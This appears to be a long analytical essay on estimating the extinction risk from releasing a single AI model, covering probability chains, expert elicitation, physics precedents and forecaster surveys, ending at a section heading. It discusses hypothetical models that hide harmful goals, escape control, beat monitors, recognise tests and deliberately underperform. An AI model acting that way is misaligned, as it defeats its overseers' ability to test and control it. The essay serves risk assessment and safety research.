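Suppose a developer is about to release a new model through its own service and will also use it internally for a year. The developer wants to estimate the probability that, during that year, the model starts a chain of events that leads to human extinction. The table covers one scenario, in which the model acts on its own, and all its numbers are invented.

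| What has to happen | Probability, given the rows above | Evidence about present models |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a harmful goal that testing missed | 0.05 | Some: alignment tests, experiments with deliberately misaligned models |
| It makes a serious attempt to escape human control | 0.1 | Some: records of use |
| Monitoring and security fail to stop it | 0.1 | Some: exercises in which people try to beat the safeguards |
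| Once free, it gains the means to kill everyone | 0.01 | Little: tests of separate skills such as hacking and biology |
| Everyone dies | 0.3 | None |

The result is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0000015, or 1.5 in a million.

The words "given the rows above" are easy to forget. They mean that the 0.1 for monitoring should be the chance that the monitors miss an attempt by a model that has already hidden its goal from the testers, and such a model is probably better than most at hiding things. This can change the result a lot. For example, if two checks each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is a skilled deceiver, in which case each check fails 82% of the time, and that otherwise each fails 2% of the time. Each check still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail together about 6.8% of the time.

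A Bayesian network represents this by giving the two checks a common cause. Each event or condition is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a probability for every combination of its causes' states. "Skilled deceiver" would be a node with arrows to both checks, so a test result that made skilled deception look more likely would raise both failure rates. Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, would be a similar node, with arrows to several of Anthropic's other claims.

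The chain leaves out any help the model gives in building a more dangerous successor. Including that help would require a second chain, and most of its links would concern future models that nobody can test. Estimating marginal risk would require two full calculations, one assuming the model is released and one assuming it is not.

### Where the probabilities would come from

Tests give the most direct evidence about the monitoring link. If a team makes 300 independent attempts to get something past the monitors and every one fails, the true success rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. In general, if all n attempts fail, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attempts like the ones the team made. METR's researcher beat Anthropic's internal monitoring with modest effort.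 On its own, this would support a probability well above 0.1 for this link, but METR also judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

Records of use are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incident as serious as the known ones, so the 3/n rule would put the rate of such incidents below about six in a billion transcripts. But those transcripts come from a small number of models. If a model has a harmful goal, every copy of it presumably has the same goal, and the model may be waiting for a situation that none of the conversations contained. A year without an escape attempt could mean that the model has no such goal or that it has one and is waiting to act on it, so the records can't be used to estimate the 0.05 separately from the 0.1 that follows it.

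Evidence about what a model could do once free of human control is indirect. METR found that AI agents lacked the means for a highly robust rogue deployment in early 2026, which supports a low probability, but choosing 0.01 rather than 0.1 or 0.0001 is a matter of judgement. Any estimate of the chance that everyone then dies is based entirely on judgement.

For misuse of biology, the data on the early links are somewhat better. Murray and colleagues cite work that starts from a measurable quantity, such as how many more science undergraduates could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza with AI's help. It then estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Estimating the chance that such an epidemic would lead to extinction is again guesswork.

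When there is not enough data, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. SaferAI uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then compare their reasoning in a facilitated discussion, and each expert answers again in private.

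In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, one critic argued that showing experts the AI model and asking them directly about the final damage would be more accurate than asking them to estimate single links. The critic pointed out that if experts agree on every link but disagree about the total, they disagree with how the organisers joined the links. A SaferAI researcher replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and that experts asked a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind.

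The critic may well be right about cyberattacks, since specialists know roughly how much damage they do in a year. Nobody has comparable experience of extinction, and answers to a direct question about it might mostly reflect people's general attitudes to AI. A chain of estimates at least lets two people find out which step they disagree about.

### Combining the links and carrying the uncertainty through

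An expert who writes down 0.01 may mean something like "between 0.003 and 0.03". In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each link from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, records the product, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the final probability is.

The range for the invented chain can be calculated by hand. If the error on each link is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and has a 90% range of a factor of three either way, the standard deviation of its logarithm is ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.668. If the five errors are independent, the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 0.668 × √5 ≈ 1.49, and the product's 90% range is a factor of 3^√5 ≈ 11.7 either way. The probability's 90% range is therefore about 0.13 to 18 in a million.

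The median is still 1.5 in a million, but the mean is 1.5 × e^(1.49²/2), or about 4.6 in a million. The mean is higher because an upward error by a given factor adds more than a downward error by the same factor subtracts. If a link's true value is equally likely to be a third of the best guess or three times it, the average is (1/3 + 3)/2 ≈ 1.67 times the best guess. The same happens at every link.

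A decision should use the mean risk estimate. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that a model carries no extinction risk and sees a 1% chance that the risk is 1 in 100. The median risk is zero, but the mean is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is the analyst's overall probability that everyone dies. A developer that multiplied its experts' best guesses would get a figure that is too low, by a factor of about three in the invented chain.

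Unfortunately the mean depends heavily on the extreme values that experts know least about. Suppose the experts widen their range for a freed model gaining the means to kill everyone, from three times either way to thirty times. No best guess has changed and the median is still 1.5 in a million, but the mean rises to about 21 in a million. (That figure caps each link at 1, because no probability can be higher. The same cap would lower the earlier mean from 4.6 to about 4.4.)

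Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because a team that underrates a model's ability to deceive will probably set the probabilities of several links too low at once. If all five errors are perfectly correlated, the 90% range widens to a factor of 3^5 = 243 each way, from about 6 in a billion to about 1 in 2,700. With the same cap, the mean becomes about 150 in a million, a hundred times the median. All of these ranges depend on the chain itself being right.

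### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI has carried out this procedure in most detail for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, ranging from amateurs who doctor invoices to leading states that steal weapons designs. Each gives an expected yearly loss in dollars:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

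They first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. One model covers attacks on small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers began with about 700 criminals or gangs who rent such software and narrowed them by size, target and method to about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if all nine of its steps succeed, from breaking into the network (60% likely) to locking the files (80%), and multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. Multiplying the most likely values gives about 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs roughly $815,000 in ransom and recovery, for a total of about $104 million a year.

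The number of attempts and the success rate are less independent than the formula suggests. The researchers estimated attempts in three ways, one of which divided known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10% to get 350 a year. With the 6.4% from their own chain, the same successes would imply nearly 550. An error in the success rate would then largely cancel out when the two factors are multiplied, because crime records constrain the number of successes better than they constrain either factor. An extinction chain can't be constrained this way because there is no record of final outcomes.

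To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. For the ransomware model alone, each expert had to give about 50 estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between led by superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). For the other eight models, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five characters with different specialisms, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

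The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, which covered espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms. Claude reasoned, in part, that AI tools might hinder attackers this skilled. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. Losing the long upper tail lowered the mean, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

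Claude and the human experts both made estimates for the small-firm ransomware model. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total damage was in places more than ten times Claude's. It was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, as expected from the arithmetic of the invented chain.

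Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve. The researchers also think extreme losses need separate treatment. They compare a world with AI to one without it, so their results don't give the marginal risk of releasing one more AI model.

SaferAI intends its general method to cover loss of control too, but its researcher said in the online discussion that the team was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk. This suggests that SaferAI's own specialists have the most difficulty quantifying the links that matter most for extinction.

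### Carlsmith's chain for existential catastrophe

The best-known chain of conditional probabilities for an outcome close to extinction is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe.

| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
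|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% |
| Building it so that it would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
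| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the rows is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the rows can raise the product that much. Adding ten percentage points to every row except the last gives 12%.

Carlsmith's figure covers every developer and half a century of future systems, so it is a kind of p(doom). To adapt his chain of probabilities to one finished model, an analyst would replace the forecasts about whether anyone can or will build such AI with a test of whether this model is capable enough to qualify. The analyst would then estimate how likely this model is to be misaligned, rather than how hard alignment is in general. The 40% for disempowerment would have to be much lower, because Carlsmith was considering systems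 far more powerful than today's. An extinction estimate would also need the probability that disempowerment leads to extinction.

All six of his numbers were judgements. Developers can now observe some of what he had to guess, such as how often models take unauthorised actions. But no one has yet observed AI disempowering humanity, or anything close to it, so there are no cases from which to estimate the last two rows.

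Long chains can also bias an estimate downwards. People are reluctant to write 95% for a step even when the earlier steps make it nearly certain, and these underestimates compound. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps that deserve 95% gets 26% instead of 74%.

### Arguing that the risk is below a line

Instead of estimating a probability, a developer could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The eight claims Anthropic made in August come close to one. Murray and colleagues explain that a risk model follows the order in which events would cause one another, while a safety case follows the logic of an argument.

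A safety case can be much simpler than a risk model, because a chain of events cannot be more probable than its least probable link. If a developer could show that its model, even after escaping, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of gaining the means to kill everyone, it could put the risk of extinction by this route below one in a million without estimating the chance of misalignment or of a failure in monitoring. Such arguments are easiest to make for weak models. As models become more capable, a developer has to rely more on showing that they are well behaved or well guarded, which is harder.

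A safety case with many parts also requires high confidence in each part. If the case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer can be only about 90% sure that all ten hold. To be 99.9% sure of all ten, the developer would need to be 99.99% sure of each. Murray and colleagues raise this problem for attempts to quantify safety cases, and accept that it partly applies to their own method.

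Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They would use a risk model's results as evidence within a safety case. This seems right for extinction, because a developer cannot show that a risk is below a threshold without some estimate of how large it might be. If the threshold is a number, such as 1 in 100,000, a developer that publishes this argument has also published an upper bound on the probability.

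## How far such a probability can be trusted

A developer that claims an extinction risk below 1 in 100,000 has no past extinctions to check its estimate against. Physicists had the same difficulty before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and before they switched on two large particle colliders. They handled the physics fairly well but were much less successful at estimating the probabilities.

### Trinity and the "three in a million"

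While designing the atomic bomb, American physicists worried that its heat might start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. According to Physics Today, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two leaders of the project, discussed the danger and concluded that they needed further experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe estimated that the first test, Trinity, would not reach the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

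Emil Konopinski and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in 1946, the year after the test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their main result: at any temperature, the heated air would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions could supply. A chain reaction was therefore unlikely to sustain itself, but they gave no probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and recommended more work.

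The number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. Kent gives the same limit and adds that the calculated chance was reportedly slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

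Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure, so in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent inferred that Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck's article.

The calculation that gave Tegmark's "Compton constant" its name may never have been done. The physicists had a good argument about energy, and one of them seems to have turned it into a number without showing how.

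### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that such collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of nuclear matter. He called a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how safety questions then spread through the media. Brookhaven's director asked four scientists, including Wilczek, for a report.

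The feared strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identified four conditions for this. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last, a collision must be able to make one, and the lump must be negatively charged. They thought each condition unlikely on theoretical grounds. Their argument has the same structure as the invented chain for an AI model, but they did not multiply probabilities.

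Jaffe and colleagues also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei travelling at very high speed, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. They put the number of relevant collisions between iron nuclei there at about 10^28, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. For another imagined disaster, in which a collision tips empty space into a different state and destroys everything, they cited an estimate of 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Dividing that by 10^47 gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the risk.

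Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the evidence from the Moon. A strangelet created there by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit something, whereas one created in a collider, where two beams meet head-on, might be almost at rest and survive. So they considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet in any one RHIC collision has to be below about 10^−19. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the bound is 2 × 10^−9 a year.

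Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the RHIC collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was a blunder. Their upper bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 × 10^−9 per year, which adds up to about 1 over 500 million years, so it is consistent with near-certain destruction. Over the planned ten years, the bound is 2 × 10^−8, which allows 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment known to kill exactly 120 people.

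The 120 is an upper bound, though, and the true figure could be anywhere below it. Kent stressed that if current physics is right, the risk is exactly zero. Likewise, an AI developer that reported "less than 1 in 100,000" would be making a different claim from one that reported "about 1 in 100,000".

The bounds also depended on assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that a strangelet might decay too soon to reach a star but still last long enough to be dangerous on Earth, in which case the evidence from exploding stars would be useless. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined loopholes of this kind. After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their claim that some of the bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", and said that they relied on theory. By Kent's account, the US government had authorised the experiments partly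 on the basis of the original version.

#### The LHC

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, argued that any such black hole should decay almost instantly, because quantum mechanics lets a heavy object decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. They then considered what would follow if this were wrong and the black holes were stable. These would usually carry an electric charge at first, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm.

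Finally, they supposed that the black holes were both stable and neutral. How fast these would grow depends on the distance at which hypothetical extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the life of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth is safe whatever the distance is. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

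Even so, the evidence from the stars was weaker than it sounds. *The Black Hole Case* notes that it rested on eight suitable white dwarfs, because the evidence from neutron stars was inconclusive. Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, though Mangano mentioned one below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

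#### Nothing comparable for AI

The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders works because cosmic rays have already caused similar collisions on the Moon, under the same physical laws and far more often than any collider will, and the Moon has survived. Developers have no comparable record for a new AI model.

The closest equivalent in AI to the cosmic-ray evidence on collider safety is the record of earlier models, which have answered a vast number of questions without causing human extinction. But developers release a new model because it can do things earlier ones could not, and any extinction risk would come from those new abilities. Dar and colleagues found that the difference in debris speed between natural and collider collisions was enough to undermine the evidence from the Moon. AI models differ more from one another than those collisions do, and nobody has a theory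 for predicting which differences matter. A model could also behave well during testing and badly after release.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Suppose a developer nevertheless finishes its calculation and gets 1.5 in a million, as in the invented chain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt the figure. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

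P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The developer has supplied only P(X|A). Say there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that if so the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.0000015 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000115,

or 11.5 in a million. About 87% of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer had proved that every link in its chain was a hundred times safer, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

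The same arithmetic rules out 10^−40 as the overall probability of disaster. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the physicists' argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is at least 10^−12.

#### How often arguments are flawed

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to calculate doses correctly, about 1–2% of doses involve a dosing error.

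A calculation can also be done correctly and still give a wrong answer because the model behind it is wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin wrongly put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not yet include radioactivity, which heats the planet.

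Dar and colleagues' argument that RHIC was safe took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still got a risk below 10^−12 a year, so the experts' conclusion held up even though they had overlooked something important.

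AI developers have no equivalent of particle physics to build on, so for them 1% looks generous.

#### What to assume if the argument fails

The other unknown, P(X|not A), is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" of its value in the LHC case.

One way to estimate the risk if the developer's argument is flawed is to ask how likely somebody would think extinction from a new model was without that argument. Someone with the earlier p(doom) of 12%, spread evenly over 40 models, would say about 0.3%. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the total becomes roughly 33 in a million. For someone whose p(doom) is 0.12%, the same reasoning gives 1.8 in a million. Both accept the same chain and the same chance of a flaw, so their totals differ only because their general views about AI do.

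So a technical estimate for one model does not avoid the argument over p(doom). That argument matters less if the developer's case is strong enough to make the second term very small, and the best way to achieve this is to add a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total falls from 11.5 to about 1.6 in a million.

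A second argument can guard against a mistake in the first. Giddings and Mangano provided one when they asked what would happen if black holes did not decay. An AI developer might argue both that its model cannot gain the means to kill everyone and that the monitors would catch any attempt. But the second argument would add very little if both depended on the belief that the model is not hiding its abilities, as several of Anthropic's claims do.

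#### Objections to the formula

Unknown errors in an argument could in general lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when the argument puts the risk near zero, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for error usually raises the estimate. A small chance of error scarcely changes a p(doom) of 10%.

A critic could also object that the formula forbids every action, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it is harmless. The three reply that when an action has no plausible way of ending the world, refraining from it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. People have described plausible ways for advanced AI to cause extinction, so this reply doesn't exempt AI developers from doing the calculation.

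### Models that can recognise a test

The developer's argument could fail in a way that an argument in physics could not, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Suppose that before testing a developer sees a 5% chance that its model has a harmful goal, and that its test would expose such a goal 90% of the time in a model that could not tell it was being tested. A harmless model always passes. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives a remaining chance of

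(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If a harmful model recognised the test 80% of the time and then behaved perfectly, the test would expose it only 18% of the time, and a pass would reduce the 5% only to 4.1%. The first probability in the developer's chain and the final probability would then both be eight times as large.

How much additional tests help depends on what they have in common. If the model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each one, ten passes in a row would bring the probability down to 0.7%. But if all the tests share a feature that gives them away, such as an artificial style of writing, the model will probably recognise either all of them or none. Ten passes would then leave the probability at 4%, hardly lower than after one pass.

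Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises one might deliberately do badly. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. If a model sabotages a task, the result shows that it will do so in at least some circumstances, whether or not it recognised the test.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, study what happens inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour, or examine records of real use. None of these methods reliably measures how often a model would misbehave if it were sure that nobody was checking, which is the number a developer needs to estimate the risk of losing control.

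### The case against using such forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI because nobody has a good way to estimate them (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They accept that extinction is possible and that probabilities can apply to unique events.

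Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. There is no reference class for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

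A good theory can make up for missing records. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on how technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has comparable equations for either.

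Narayanan and Kapoor show that when a forecaster has neither records nor theory, past success would prove little about their estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. An estimate of 1.5 in a million falls in this range. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about two million comparable models, none of which had caused extinction, for the record alone to support it.

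Most published estimates of extinction risk may be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A scoring rule can also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a small one for exaggerating the risk.

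In September 2026 they reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology with a new preface, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They denied being hostile to numbers in general, and Narayanan advises a large AI forecasting project. They wanted the people who are given these estimates, especially policymakers, to understand that they were not produced by a validated method.

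#### Replies

The main reply comes from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that people who manage risks usually have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. A developer with a finished model is in a similar position. It must either release the model or hold it back, and either decision relies on some view of the danger, even if the developer never writes that view down.

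A reader of the 2024 essay made a related point in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about which way a policy would move it. They partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. However, that principle is about who has to justify a restriction, and it doesn't reduce the risk.

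Neither reply works for a very small probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that a tiny probability of an enormous loss could be used to justify anything, and dismisses it because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of p(doom), but not of an estimate of 11.5 in a million for one model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest on model error. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that no model can be used to calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess it. In the example above, 10 of the 11.5 in a million came from two such guesses. Their objection does not apply equally to every link in the chain. Tests of monitoring supply a reference class of sorts, but the last two links have neither a reference class nor a theory.

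### What forecasters have said

If experts converged on a probability after comparing their reasons, that would be some evidence that it reflected the real risk. The most thorough test of whether they converge was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. For months, its organisers, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had specialists and superforecasters predict various dangers and try to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded.

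*AI as Normal Technology* reports estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The organisers noted that few participants changed their minds.

The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. The researchers also surveyed members of the public about extinction. The median was a few per cent when people answered in percentages, but below one in a million when they answered as odds of "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some familiar rare events. Most people presumably have no settled belief behind either number. They tend to keep percentages between 1 and 99, but "1 in X" lets them add as many zeros as they like. A developer that asks experts about the last links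 in its chain needs to consider whether the question's format is affecting their answers too.

The same institute then brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly investigate why they disagree. The concerned participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in how they saw the world, so more discussion of AI would probably not have removed it.

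*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period, a much lower threshold than extinction, given different rates of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI would still be an assistant to human workers, and with rapid progress it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow case and 1% in the rapid one, rising to 1% and 5% by 2050.

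A February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk produced the highest median, a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. All 59 had chosen to work on these dangers and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

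| Who answered | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% |
| Sceptical group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
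| Forecasting Research Institute experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different events. But the two groups in the adversarial collaboration answered the same question, and their probabilities still differed by a factor of about 170 after each group had heard the other's best arguments. No average of such answers deserves much confidence, and it would be a mistake to report one without showing the disagreement.

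None of these people estimated the risk from a single model. Their answers are relevant to it mainly through P(X|not A), the risk that remains if a developer's argument fails. They vary so widely that accounting for this risk could add almost nothing to the original estimate or far more than the estimate itself. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that even Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own figure, says "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

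### What an unreliable number is still good for

A number this uncertain cannot show that a model's extinction risk is below one in a million, but it could still support a warning. Doubts about a calculation can raise a tiny estimate many times over, but only very strong doubts would make a large one negligible. Suppose a developer calculated a risk of 1% instead of 1.5 in a million. Someone who thought the calculation 90% likely to be flawed, and who would put the risk at 0.1% if it were, would still arrive at 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%, or about 1 in 500.

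Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. Suppose the chain gives 1.5 in a million for last year's model and 6 in a million for this year's. If the experts overestimated the chance that an escaped model could kill everyone, but by the same factor each time, both figures are too high and the new model still carries four times the risk. The developer should make this comparison before adding the allowance for a flawed argument, because adding 10 in a million to both would shrink the ratio from 4 to about 1.4. The comparison fails if the new model differs in a way the chain does not account for, for example if it is the first that can reliably recognise when it is being tested.

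The calculation can also help a developer decide what to work on. In the invented case, halving the chance that monitoring fails would lower the total only from 11.5 to 10.7 in a million, while halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would lower it to about 6.5. So the developer would do better to pay outsiders to look for flaws in its argument than to improve its monitors. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they object only when governments rely on them.

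Forecasts of smaller disasters can give some idea of whose judgement to trust. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a method against smaller, more common events if it also predicts them. Tetlock is now involved in a project that has AI systems forecast harms caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the project's forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts for smaller losses long before then.

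That check will be slow. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, so nine years without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Small accidents may also be poor evidence about the risk from a model that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control. They would be more informative about misuse and ordinary failures, where the harm is more likely to grow gradually.

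## Whether a model with a known catastrophic risk should be released

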